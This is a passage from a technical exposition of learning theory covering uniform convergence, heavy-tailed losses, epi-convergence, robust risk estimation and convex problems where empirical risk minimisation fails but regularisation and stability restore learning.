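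The number of brackets depends on the tails of P. For ε = 0.01, K is about 2.6 for a standard normal distribution and about 64 for a standard Cauchy distribution. The logarithm of the covering number grows with the length of the interval, so it is about 25 times as large for the Cauchy.

A second proof does not require the inputs to lie in an interval. It uses a law from *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022), whose main condition is that the logarithm of the covering number, divided by n, tends to zero at every scale, with distances measured only on the sample inputs. Divide the line into cells of length ε. If k cells contain sample inputs, rounding each function to a multiple of ε at one sample input per cell leaves at most (1/ε + 1)ᵏ possibilities. Because there are only countably many cells, k/n tends to zero under any fixed P, so the main condition holds.

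van Handel (2010), in *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property*, shows which kind of compactness is behind such results. Take a bounded class that is separable, meaning that countably many of its functions approximate all the others pointwise. Under a mild condition on the input space, the class obeys the uniform law for every fixed distribution exactly when, for every distribution μ, finitely many balls of any given radius cover it in the average distance under μ. Bounded Lipschitz functions on the line meet this condition, since functions that are close on a long enough interval are also close on average. Separability is essential. Wolf's functions that equal 1 on a finite set of real numbers have finite covers in every average distance, yet they violate the uniform law under every continuous distribution. No countable selection of them can approximate all the others.

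### What is lost without compact inputs

On the line, the functions can take the values 0 and 1 in any combination on points at least 1 apart, such as the integers. The class therefore has infinite fat-shattering dimension at every scale up to 1/2, and no single sample size works for all distributions. The sample size needed grows with the number of points over which P spreads the inputs, as with the memorising classifier on k fixed points. A bounded interval contains only a limited number of points at least 1 apart, and the covering bound gives one sample size that works for every distribution.

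ERMs can also fail to converge uniformly over inputs. Suppose the inputs have a standard normal distribution, so that the support is the whole real line, and all labels are 0. The zero function is the only population risk minimiser. For every sample, a function that is 0 up to the largest sample input and then rises to 1 is an ERM, and its largest difference from the zero function is 1. Its risk tends to zero only because inputs beyond the largest one in the sample become increasingly rare as the sample grows.

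The ERM in this example converges uniformly to zero on every bounded interval and fails only in the tails. For Lipschitz functions, compact inputs are therefore needed for a rate that holds across all distributions and for accuracy at every input simultaneously, but not for consistency under a fixed distribution.

### Smooth regression with an unknown bound

The theorem on uniform convergence over inputs requires a fixed compact class of functions, so users have to know in advance how steep or curved the true function can be. Gustafson, Hirn and colleagues (2018), in *Structural Risk Minimization for C^{1,1}(ℝᵈ) Regression*, remove this requirement by letting the class grow with the sample. Their models are differentiable functions whose gradient is Lipschitz. The title refers to functions on all of Euclidean space, but the convergence theorems are for inputs in the unit ball because the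 proofs require compact classes.

The smoothness norm is the largest of three numbers: the maximum size of the function, the maximum size of its gradient, and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Limiting only the last would not give a compact class, because every linear function, however steep, has a constant gradient, whose Lipschitz constant is zero. If all three are at most B, the logarithm of the covering number at scale ε is at most a constant times (B/ε)^(d/2). The exponent for Lipschitz functions is d, twice as large. For d = 10 and B/ε = 10, (B/ε)^(d/2) is 100,000, while (B/ε)^d is 10 billion.

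The labels are the values of a true function plus normal noise, so the squared loss has no upper bound. But the largest of n normal errors grows very slowly with n, so Gustafson and colleagues can treat the loss as bounded on nearly every sample, with a bound that grows slowly enough for the covering argument to work. If B = n^(1/(2D)), where D is the larger of d and 5, the largest gap between empirical and population risk over the growing class tends to zero with probability one.

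Their second theorem also assumes that the input density is at least some c > 0 on the ball. The ERM then converges uniformly over the ball to the true function. The proof resembles the calculation for Lipschitz functions above. A small mean squared error confines any large errors to a region of small probability. Because the density is at least c, that region cannot contain a large ball, and the limit on the gradient prevents the error from growing much inside the region.

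The theorem states the same limit B as before, but its proof uses one that grows much more slowly, n^(1/(16D²)). In five or fewer dimensions, the stated limit is n^(1/10) and the proof's limit is n^(1/400). A true function with smoothness 2 enters the class after 1,024 examples under the stated limit, but only after about 10¹²⁰ under the proof's limit. The error bound in the proof is also never smaller than n^(−1/50) in these dimensions, so it cannot guarantee an error below 0.1 with fewer than 10⁵⁰ examples. The proof establishes that the ERM converges, but its bounds are not useful for samples of any realistic size.

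## Losses and inputs without bounds, 1988 to 2026

Gustafson and colleagues could treat the squared loss as bounded because the largest of n normal errors grows very slowly with n. Many data sets have heavier tails. In *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014), Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi recall that Benoit Mandelbrot and Eugene Fama documented power-law behaviour in asset prices in the early 1960s. For losses between 0 and B, the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality is −2nε²/B², so the inequality is useless when B is infinite.

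Suppose a model predicts every label by one constant under squared loss. The labels are 0, except that one in 100,000 is +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability, so they have mean 0 and variance 10. The ERM is the sample mean, and its excess risk is the square of that mean. About 90% of samples of 10,000 examples contain no large label, and the ERM is then 0, the correct value. In most of the others, a single large label moves the ERM to 0.1 or −0.1, for an excess risk of 0.01. An excess risk at least this large occurs in about 9% of samples, compared with 0.16% for normal labels of the same variance. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) attributes such errors to the combination of heavy tails, which produce misleading points, and the rapid growth of the squared loss, which gives those points a large influence.

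The log loss, −ln p for an outcome the model gave probability p, can be infinite even with finitely many outcomes. An example is the class of all probability distributions over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models predict. The ERM gives each token its frequency in the sample. If a token has true probability one in ten million, it is absent from about 90% of samples of a million independent tokens. When it is absent, the ERM gives it probability zero and so has infinite population risk.

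The class in this example is compact, but compactness bounds the log loss only if it also keeps the probabilities away from zero. It does so for a softmax network whose scores are jointly continuous in the weights and inputs, when both are restricted to compact sets. The scores are then bounded, so the probabilities have a positive lower bound.

### An integrable bound

The classical substitute for a bounded loss is the condition in Jennrich's law: a function G with finite expectation such that |ℓ(z,f)| ≤ G(z) for every model f in the class. It extends any uniform law for bounded losses. Replace every model's loss by zero on the examples where G(z) > K, and write Δ_K for the largest gap between the empirical and population risks of these truncated losses. Then

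Δ ≤ Δ_K + (1/n)·Σ G(zᵢ)·1[G(zᵢ) > K] + E(G(Z)·1[G(Z) > K]),

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because G has a finite expectation, the last term is below ε for large enough K. The law of large numbers then brings the middle term below 2ε. The truncated losses lie between −K and K, so the theorems for bounded losses can handle Δ_K. The argument gives no rate, since the right K depends on the unknown tail of G. If G² also has a finite expectation, the last term is at most E(G²)/K.

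For independent draws, uniform convergence with probability one requires nearly the same condition. Write Δₙ for the gap after n examples. The nth loss is the sum of the first n losses minus the sum of the first n − 1, so for every f simultaneously

|ℓ(zₙ,f) − R(f)| ≤ nΔₙ + (n − 1)Δₙ₋₁.

If Δₙ tends to zero, the largest value of the left side over the class, divided by n, also tends to zero. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this is possible only if the largest value of |ℓ(Z,f) − R(f)| over the class has a finite expectation. If the population risks are bounded, the losses therefore have an integrable bound.

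Linear predictions with unrestricted weights have no such bound under squared loss, and Ferguson's densities have none even on compact sets. In these cases, either the proof has to avoid using uniform convergence, or the user has to change the average or the loss.

### Epi-convergence

Epi-convergence is weaker than uniform convergence but is designed for minimisers. Royset (2020), in *Set-Convergence and Its Application*, credits the name to Roger Wets and notes that Ennio De Giorgi and co-authors arrived independently at the same notion, which they called Γ-convergence. The functions Rₙ epi-converge to R if two conditions hold at every θ:

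- for every sequence θₙ → θ, the lower limit of Rₙ(θₙ) is at least R(θ);
- for some sequence θₙ → θ, the upper limit of Rₙ(θₙ) is at most R(θ).

The spike used earlier to illustrate Newey's theorem, with height 1 and a base from 0 to 2/n, shows how epi-convergence differs from uniform convergence. Adding it to a continuous R preserves epi-convergence, because the constant sequence θₙ = 0 avoids the spike, but uniform convergence fails because Δ = 1 for every n. Subtracting the spike violates the lower condition along θₙ = 1/n, and a downward spike can create a false minimum.

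**Theorem.** Suppose Rₙ epi-converges to R, each θ̂ₙ minimises Rₙ to within τₙ, where τₙ → 0, and all the θ̂ₙ lie in one compact set. Then the limit of every convergent subsequence of θ̂ₙ minimises R.

To prove it, let a subsequence of θ̂ₙ converge to θ̄. By the lower condition, R(θ̄) is at most the lower limit of Rₙ(θ̂ₙ) along the subsequence. For any θ, let θₙ → θ be the sequence from the upper condition. Since Rₙ(θ̂ₙ) ≤ Rₙ(θₙ) + τₙ, that lower limit is at most R(θ). Hence R(θ̄) ≤ R(θ) for every θ, so θ̄ minimises R.

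If R has only one minimiser, the whole sequence converges to it, because a sequence in a compact set converges when all its convergent subsequences have the same limit. *Scale space consistency of piecewise constant least squares estimators* summarises the argument as "epi-convergence + compactness + uniqueness".

Royset gives an example of what can go wrong without the compact set. The functions max(−1, x/n) epi-converge to the zero function, but each has minimum −1, attained only at x ≤ −n. As n grows, the minimisers tend to −∞, and the minimum values stay at −1 instead of converging to 0, the minimum of the limit function.

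Wald's argument establishes the lower condition for any non-negative loss that is lower semicontinuous in θ, meaning that its value at θ never exceeds the lower limit of its values at nearby points. This holds even where R(θ) is infinite, because the law of large numbers still applies to the smallest loss within each small ball. The theorem's proof needs the upper condition only at one population risk minimiser, and the ordinary law of large numbers establishes it there if the risk is finite. So for such losses and a compact parameter set, the ERM approaches the set of minimisers even if the loss has no integrable bound.

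The token frequencies in the example above therefore converge to the true probabilities. Their excess risk also tends to zero, since the sample eventually contains all 50,000 tokens. But with an infinite vocabulary, such as all finite strings, every sample misses some string of positive probability. If the true distribution has finite risk, the ERM's excess risk is infinite for every n, even though each frequency converges. In general, the theorem implies consistency only when R is continuous at the minimisers, and it gives no rate of convergence.

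Dupacova and Wets (1988) used epi-convergence in *Asymptotic Behavior of Statistical Estimators and of Optimal Solutions of Stochastic Optimization* to generalise the consistency theorems of Wald and Huber. They express constraints by giving forbidden parameters an infinite loss, and they don't require a unique minimiser. They allow any estimates of the data distribution that converge in distribution to P. Their 1986 working paper lists the conditions on the loss. The loss must be continuous in the data, and extreme data must contribute negligibly to the risk of each model. Near each θ, moving to θ′ may lower the loss by at most a bounded function of the example times the distance moved. The absolute loss |θ − y| meets this last condition. The squared loss (θ − y)² violates it when labels are unbounded, because its slope grows with |y|.

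In *Epi-Convergence of Expectation Functions under Varying Measures and Integrands* (2022), Feinberg, Kasyanov and Royset prove the lower condition under an integrability requirement that restricts only large negative losses, so non-negative losses satisfy it. They also let the loss function change with n, which covers numerical approximations and classes that grow with the sample. *Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators* (2017) applies epi-convergence to densities fitted by log loss, and *Optimal Regularization for a Data Source* applies it to penalty functions learned from samples.

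An unbounded loss requires a further condition when the data are contaminated. Moving a fraction 1/k of the probability from 0 to k hardly changes a distribution when k is large, yet it raises the mean by 1. *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2020) therefore also compares the expectations of a function φ, which grows at least as fast as the losses, when measuring how close two distributions are.

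### The small-ball method

Rare large values raise an average of squares, so they cannot make a lower bound on it fail. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, illustrates this with a variable Z for which |Z| = 2√n with probability 1/n² and |Z| = 1 otherwise. The average of Z² over n draws is therefore always at least 1. When n = 10,000, about one in 10,000 such samples contains the large value, 200, which raises the average from 1 to about 5.

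Mendelson builds an analysis of ERM for squared loss on this asymmetry. Let f\* be the best model in a closed convex class, and write h = f − f\* and ξ = f\*(x) − y. The loss of f minus the loss of f\* is

h(x)² + 2ξh(x).

For the ERM, the sample average of this expression is at most zero. A model f therefore cannot be the ERM if the average of h² exceeds twice the absolute value of the average of ξh. If the class is convex, the expected value of ξh is never negative, so only sampling error can make its average negative.

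To bound the average of h² from below, Mendelson assumes a small-ball condition. There must be constants κ > 0 and q > 0 such that, for any two models in the class, their difference h satisfies

P(|h(X)| ≥ κ‖h‖) ≥ q,

where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h. For a single h, at least qn/2 of the examples then satisfy |h| ≥ κ‖h‖, except with a probability exponentially small in n. On such samples the average of h² is at least qκ²‖h‖²/2, however heavy the upper tail. Mild moment conditions suffice. If E(h⁴) is at most 3(E(h²))², as for normal variables, the condition holds with κ = 1/2 and q = 0.1875.

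The main theorem bounds ‖f̂ − f\*‖ by twice the larger of two quantities, with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−nq²/2), where q is a constant from the small-ball condition. The first quantity depends only on the class and limits how far a model can be from f\* while agreeing with it on the sample. The second measures how strongly the noise ξ correlates with differences between models, and is zero when there is no noise.

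This improves the rate even for bounded data. Consider linear functions of d independent bounded inputs whose absolute weights sum to at most r, with noise of size σ. For large samples, the earlier theorem for bounded classes gives a squared error of order r²d/n, while Mendelson gets σ²d/n. With r = 10 and σ = 1, the new bound is 100 times smaller, apart from constants.

The method does not remove the error caused by heavy-tailed labels. In the example with labels of ±1,000, two constants differ by the same amount at every input, so the small-ball condition holds trivially and all the error comes from the noise term. If the noise has only a finite variance σ², the error at confidence 1 − δ can be of order σ/√(nδ), which grows quickly as δ shrinks.

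The condition also fails for models that differ only on rare inputs. Threshold classifiers with thresholds 0.5 and 0.501 disagree on 0.1% of uniform inputs, and closer thresholds disagree on fewer, so no fixed q works for all pairs. Bounded classes need not satisfy a uniform small-ball condition, as *Learning bounded subsets of L_p* (2020) notes. Mendelson's *Extending the small-ball method* (2017) drops this requirement and covers ERM under a condition that links the variance of the excess loss to its mean. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends the original small-ball method to stationary sequences in which the dependence between observations decays exponentially with the time between them.

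### Robust estimates of the risk

If the sample average is a poor estimate of the mean, a user can minimise a better one. Brownlees and colleagues use an estimator by Olivier Catoni. For losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ of one model, it is the number μ that solves

Σ φ(a(ℓᵢ − μ)) = 0,

where φ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, φ(−x) = −φ(x), and a > 0 is a tuning parameter. With φ(x) = x, the solution would be the ordinary average. Catoni's φ is nearly the same for small x but grows only logarithmically, which limits the influence of any one observation.

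If the variance is at most v and a is chosen suitably, Catoni's estimate is within about √(2v·ln(1/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For v = 10, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.01%, this bound is 0.14, compared with 3.16 from Chebyshev's inequality for the ordinary average. On 9,999 labels of 0 and one of 1,000, Catoni's estimator tuned for 99% confidence gives 0.04, whereas the average is 0.1.

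Brownlees and colleagues compute the robust estimate for each model's losses and select the model with the smallest estimate. The basic inequality still applies, with these estimates in place of the empirical risks. For m models, the largest gap is at most about √(2v·ln(m/δ)/n). For infinite classes, Brownlees and colleagues use covers at many scales, as in Dudley's bound, and obtain a rate of order 1/√n if the classes are not too rich. They prove that heavy tails weaken the bound only slightly if the losses have uniformly bounded variance, and remark that no such bound can hold for ordinary ERM.

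The method is no longer plain ERM, and the user must know a bound v on the variance of every model's loss. For squared loss, this means controlling the fourth moments of the errors. One of the two main theorems also requires the largest difference between any two models' losses to be bounded. The other instead requires a condition on distances measured on the sample.

Median-of-means estimators do not require knowing v. They divide the sample into blocks, average within each block and take the median of the averages. With ten blocks, one label of 1,000 changes only one block average, and the median remains 0. The number of blocks depends on the desired confidence. These estimators also work when the variance is infinite, provided some moment of order above 1 is finite. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) develops Catoni-type methods for the same setting.

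*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) applies truncation to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It uses a robust loss and inputs with tail index β > 2, where a smaller β means heavier tails. Truncating at level M introduces a bias proportional to M^(2−β). Balancing this bias against the sampling error gives a rate of roughly n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)), which is n^(−1/2) for β = 3 and n^(−1/3) for β = 2.5. Unknown constants remain a practical obstacle. In *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026), the guarantee for ERM depends on a uniform bound that the user does not know, which makes the method hard to calibrate.

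### Gaps scaled by a moment

A different remedy keeps the ordinary average but allows a larger gap for models with more variable losses. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, start from relative deviation bounds for the 0–1 loss, which divide the gap R(f) − Rₙ(f) by √R(f). A classifier with small risk has an empirical risk with small variance, so its gap should be small too. One consequence is that, for any c > 0,

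P(some f has R(f) > (1 + c)·Rₙ(f) + ε) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−ncε/(4(1 + c))),

where m is the growth function. For threshold classifiers, 10,000 examples and c = 1, every population risk is at most twice the empirical risk plus 0.012, with 95% confidence. The 1971 bound allows a gap of 0.11.

To reach unbounded losses, they write a non-negative loss as the integral over t > 0 of the indicator that the loss exceeds t. Each indicator is a 0–1 loss, so the relative bound applies to it. Integrating over t gives the gap for the original loss, except that beyond a high cut-off they use the tail probability itself. With probability at least 1 − 4·S·exp(−nε²/4), every model then satisfies approximately

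R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ ε·[1/2 + √(1 + ln(1/ε)/2)]·√(E(ℓ(Z,f)²)),

where S is the expected number of ways in which the events "the loss of f exceeds t" can divide 2n examples. If S grows polynomially, the rate is 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. When only the moment of order p is finite, with 1 < p < 2, the gap scales with that moment and the rate falls to n^(−(p−1)/p), again up to logarithms. For p = 1.5 this is n^(−1/3).

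When the predictor is a constant and the loss is squared error, the events are the complements of intervals, and S is about 2n². With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the population risk of any constant, however large, exceeds its empirical risk by at most 0.072 times the root mean square of its loss. For normal labels, this root mean square is at most √3 times the population risk, so the population risk is at most 14% above the empirical risk. This percentage tends to zero as n grows, so ERM is consistent without a compact parameter set. If the root mean square is not bounded by a multiple of the population risk, the bound does not rule out an empirical risk minimiser whose loss has a huge second moment and whose population risk is far above its empirical risk.

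Vapnik had stated one-sided versions of these bounds, but Cortes and colleagues found his proofs incorrect or incomplete. They gave new proofs and also proved bounds in the opposite direction. They argue that losses under importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by the ratio of the target density to the training density, often have no suitable integrable bound. If the unweighted losses lie in [0,1], the ratio is such a bound, since its mean is 1, but it doesn't give a convergence rate. A rate does follow if the ratio has a finite second moment. For a standard normal target and normal training data with mean 0, this requires a training variance above 1/2. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) tightens the results for unbounded losses by using covering numbers.

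*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) bounds how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk, for non-negative losses and with the empirical risk taken as the ordinary average. It assumes a uniform bound on the moments of order p, with 1 < p ≤ 2, and covers infinite classes through their Rademacher complexity. For p = 2, the dependence on confidence is the same as for bounded losses. The basic inequality requires a bound in this direction over the whole class, but its other term, Rₙ(f\*) − R(f\*), can still be large when the loss has a heavy upper tail.

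*Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) likewise uses concentration only at a fixed population risk minimiser. It assumes smooth losses, whose gradients change at a limited rate, and a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the function's value and its minimum. If the smallest population risk is of order 1/n and the constants are bounded, the excess risk is of order 1/n², up to a factor that depends on the confidence level. A squared-loss example shows that smoothness and strong convexity alone do not guarantee this rate.

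### Capping the log loss

In next-token prediction, the user can bound the loss by changing the model slightly. Let p be the model's probability for a token, V the size of the vocabulary and α a number between 0 and 1. Replace p by

q = (1 − α)p + α/V.

Since q is at least α/V, the log loss is at most ln(V/α). For V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, this is about 15.4 nats (units of log loss using the natural logarithm). In the vocabulary example, a missed token with probability one in ten million now adds about 0.0000015 nats to the population risk instead of making it infinite. Generalisation bounds for large language models use the same method.

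Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −ln(1 − α), because q ≥ (1 − α)p. For α = 0.01, this is 0.01005 nats. A smaller α reduces the maximum increase and raises the cap only logarithmically. With α = 0.0001, the increase is at most 0.0001 nats and the cap is 20.0. If α = 1/n, the increase approaches zero as the sample grows, and the cap is ln(Vn).

A bounded loss does not make the class small, because the smoothed loss is still steep near p = 0. For α = 0.01, raising p from 0 to one in ten million lowers the loss by 0.4 nats. A cover of the class must therefore resolve tiny differences in probability, which can make the cover larger.

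Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent examples, and tokens in one document are not independent. If each document counts as one example and its loss is the average over its tokens, the cap remains 15.4 nats. For one fixed model and a million independent documents, the empirical risk is then within 0.021 nats of the population risk with 95% confidence. If the loss is instead the sum over tokens, it can reach 15,400 nats for a document of 1,000 tokens.

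The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, and the original may still have infinite population risk. When generating text, the smoothed model would draw about one token in 100 uniformly from the vocabulary, or about ten in a text of 1,000 tokens. A developer who smooths only for evaluation avoids these random tokens, but the bound then applies to a different model from the one that generates the text.

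## Problems that can be learned although uniform convergence fails, 2009 to 2026

For yes/no classification and regression with bounded labels, a class is learnable with a sample size that works for all distributions only if it has uniform convergence. The key theorem of 1989 seemed to extend this to learning problems in general, apart from trivial cases. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gave a convex problem for which uniform convergence and ERM both fail, but which can be learned with a small change to ERM. The paper builds on two papers from 2009.

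### A convex problem that defeats ERM

The setting is Vapnik's general learning setting, which consists of a set of models, a set of examples and a bounded loss for each pair of model and example. The examples need no labels. In clustering, for instance, a model is a set of k centres, and its loss on a point is the squared distance to the nearest centre. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk tends to zero at a single rate that holds for all distributions.

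In a simplified form of their example, a model is a vector w = (w₁, …, w_d) in the unit ball, so Σwᵢ² ≤ 1. A data point consists of d independent fair bits α₁, …, α_d, and the loss is Σαᵢwᵢ². This loss is convex in w and lies between 0 and 1. Each bit has mean 1/2, so the population risk is half of Σwᵢ², and w = 0 is its only minimiser.

If a coordinate's bit is 0 in every example, the sample contains no information about that coordinate. The vector with 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere then has empirical risk 0 and population risk 1/2, so it is an ERM with excess risk 1/2. A given coordinate is unseen in this way with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and at least one of the d coordinates is unseen with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^d. For d = 5,000, the latter probability is 99.2% with n = 10 and 0.5% with n = 20. For d = 5,000,000 and n = 20, it is 99%.

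With infinitely many coordinates, almost every sample of any size leaves some coordinate unseen, so Δ is at least 1/2 for every n. The unit ball is still closed and bounded but no longer compact. The vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are all √2 apart, so no ball of radius below 0.7 contains two of them, and finitely many such balls cannot cover the unit ball. For any finite d, the unit ball is compact and Jennrich's law applies, but the sample size needed grows with d.

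The original loss is the square root of Σαᵢ(wᵢ − xᵢ)², where x is a random point and αᵢ = 0 means that its ith coordinate is missing. The task is to find the centre of an unknown distribution from incomplete observations, so a learner cannot answer 0 every time, as it could in the simplified form.

In the simplified form, w = 0 is also an ERM, so a lucky choice among the ERMs would succeed. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the small term 0.01·Σ2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)², which pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1 and makes the empirical risk strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. If this minimiser had length below 1, slightly increasing an unseen coordinate would lower the added term, leave the rest of the empirical risk unchanged and keep the vector inside the ball, contradicting minimality. The minimiser therefore has length 1 and a population risk of at least 1/2, while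 w = 0 has a risk of at most 0.01.

### Why a small penalty restores learning

Regularised ERM minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the last example with λ = 0.1, the ith coordinate of the minimiser lies between 0 and 0.2·2⁻ⁱ, even if the sample never reveals that coordinate. The minimiser's population risk is then below 0.017 for every sample and any number of coordinates.

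This works for every convex loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance in w. Adding the penalty makes the loss λ-strongly convex, which means it is still convex after (λ/2)·‖w‖² is subtracted. The proof bounds how far the minimiser moves when one example changes. In the following steps, L instead bounds the slope of the strongly convex loss.

1. Replace one of the n examples by a fresh one, and let w and w′ be the minimisers before and after. By strong convexity, the original empirical risk at w′ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)·‖w′ − w‖².
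2. The two empirical risks differ in only one example, which has weight 1/n. Since w′ minimises the second, the excess in the first is at most (2L/n)·‖w′ − w‖.
3. Together these give ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 4L/(λn), so the loss on any example changes by at most 4L²/(λn).
4. The removed example is a fresh example for w′. On average, then, the loss on a fresh example exceeds the loss on a sample example by at most 4L²/(λn). The expected empirical risk of w is at most the smallest population risk, because w does at least as well on the sample as the best fixed model. The expected excess risk is therefore at most 4L²/(λn).

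The argument does not use a cover or the number of coordinates. If the original loss has slope at most 1 on the unit ball, the penalty raises the slope to at most 1 + λ and the best model's risk by at most λ/2. The expected excess risk under the original loss is then at most λ/2 + 4(1 + λ)²/(λn). For 10,000 examples and λ = 0.028, this bound is 0.029. The best λ and the resulting bound both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

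The penalty adds the same amount to a model's empirical and population risks, so it leaves Δ unchanged. With infinitely many coordinates Δ is still at least 1/2 for every n, yet ERM on the penalised loss is consistent. (The key theorem survives because this consistency is not "non-trivial" in its sense: at every level of risk, vectors along unseen coordinates look better than they are.)

Uniform convergence fails here even on a tiny ball, so the penalty's effect cannot be explained the way textbooks often explain it, as a substitute for a limit on ‖w‖ that makes the class smaller. A limit chosen in advance also cannot replace the penalty, because as the sample grows it would have to shrink to 0 if the unknown centre is 0 and approach 1 if the centre is a vector of length 1.

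### Stability as the general condition

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this argument into a characterisation of learnability. Write A(S) for the model that a rule A picks from the sample S, and S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample with its ith example replaced. The rule is uniformly replace-one stable if, for all samples, all replacements and every test example z,

(1/n)·Σ |ℓ(z, A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ℓ(z, A(S))| ≤ s(n),

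where the sum runs over the n examples and s(n) tends to zero. It is an asymptotic ERM if, under every distribution, its empirical risk exceeds the minimum by at most e(n) on average, where e(n) also tends to zero. A problem is learnable exactly when some rule has both properties, and the expected excess risk of that rule is at most s(n) + e(n).

Sufficiency follows as in step 4. For the converse, any rule that learns the problem can be applied to only √n of the n examples. The new rule still learns, but more slowly. It is stable because replacing one example usually leaves its output unchanged, and its empirical risk is close to its population risk because it did not use most of the sample.

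We still have to show that the new rule nearly minimises the empirical risk. The original rule learns under every distribution, including the one that draws examples at random from the sample itself. Given a small subsample, it therefore finds a model whose empirical risk on the whole sample is near the minimum. A small subsample is also an ordinary sample from P, so the same model has nearly the smallest population risk. The two minima must therefore be close. Since the new rule's empirical and population risks agree and its population risk is nearly minimal, its empirical risk is nearly minimal too, which makes it an asymptotic ERM.

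This construction proves that a stable rule exists, but the rule it gives is impractical: with 10,000 examples, it discards 9,900. Every asymptotic ERM succeeds for a learnable class of yes/no classifiers, but in the general setting some succeed and others fail. The theorem does not identify a good one in advance.

In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved a similar theorem in which stability means that deleting an example has little effect on the loss on that example. ERM itself is stable in this sense under all distributions if and only if it is consistent under all distributions. The equivalence can fail when only one distribution is considered. If every model has population risk 1, as in the reversed version of Wolf's functions, ERM is trivially consistent but may be completely unstable.

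### How many examples ERM needs in d dimensions

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that ERM can fail with only 6n coordinates, whereas the first counterexample needs more than 2ⁿ. He takes 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, with pairwise inner products of at most 1/2. Each example selects a random half of these vectors, and the loss of w is the larger of 1/2 and the greatest inner product of w with a selected vector. This loss is convex and has slope at most 1.

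If n ≤ d/6, then with probability above 1/2 there is some vector v that no example selects. The empirical risk of v is 1/2, the smallest possible value, so ERM can choose it. But a fresh example selects v half the time and then gives it a loss of 1, so v's population risk is 3/4. For 1,000 examples and 6,000 parameters, ERM can therefore have an excess risk of 1/4, while the bound for regularised ERM with λ = 0.09 is below 0.1. Feldman proves similar failures for smooth losses and for a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, so the type of penalty matters.

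Another of his examples uses only two dimensions. It has m points spaced evenly around the edge of the unit disc, each with a ramp that rises to height 1 at the point and is zero except very close to it. The loss is the sum of a random half of the ramps. The disc is compact, and the loss is convex, continuous and between 0 and 1. For fixed m, ERM is consistent by Jennrich's law. But if m is much larger than 2ⁿ, some ramp is probably absent from every loss in a sample of size n, and the point at its top has empirical risk 0 and population risk 1/2. No sample size works for every m, because the ramps become steeper as m grows. Other algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples for an excess risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

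With d parameters and slopes of at most 1, uniform convergence to within ε requires about d/ε² examples. Feldman proved that ERM needs at least about d/ε + 1/ε², and left open whether this is enough. In *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved that this many examples is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With a million parameters and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, uniform convergence needs 10 billion examples, ERM 100 million and regularised ERM 10,000.

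ERM needs fewer samples because the losses are convex. Subtracting from each loss its tangent at the best model w\* leaves a remainder that is never negative. If w\* lies inside the ball, the remainder's expected value at w is exactly the excess risk of w. Telling a coin with bias 1/2 + ε from one with bias 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but telling bias 2ε from bias ε takes only about 1/ε. The remainder behaves like the second pair of coins, so a finite cover of the ball, with about (1/ε)^d centres, leads to a d/ε term in the sample size. The tangents contribute the 1/ε² term, which does not depend on the dimension.

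In Feldman's main example, w = 0 is also an ERM, and he asked whether the bad minimiser could be the only one. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) constructed such a problem with 6n parameters. One part of the parameter vector records which examples the sample contains. A convex function of this part and a second part pulls the second towards a vector that fits those examples and does badly on the rest. With probability at least 1/2, every model whose empirical risk is within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

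Very accurate optimisation is therefore harmful in this problem. For 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is 0.000001, while regularised ERM stops about 0.01 above the minimum, ignoring constants. Whether all models can fail at some accuracy between these two is still open. Gradient descent confined to the ball also overfits once the step size times the number of steps is of order n^(3/2). *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) lists stochastic gradient descent and a stable form of gradient descent among the methods that need far fewer examples than ERM.

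Burla and Livni started by asking whether a typical deep network that fits its training data perfectly will also do well on new data. Their theorem concerns the worst-case convex problem, so it does not predict how any particular network will perform. It does imply that no good property shared by ERMs can explain why regularised ERM and similar methods succeed on all convex problems.

### Good and bad ERMs for one multiclass problem

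Ordinary classification with many labels has a similar gap. In *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) use a star and the names of sets as labels. For each set A of inputs that is finite or has a finite complement, the class contains the classifier that outputs the name of A on inputs in A and a star on all others.

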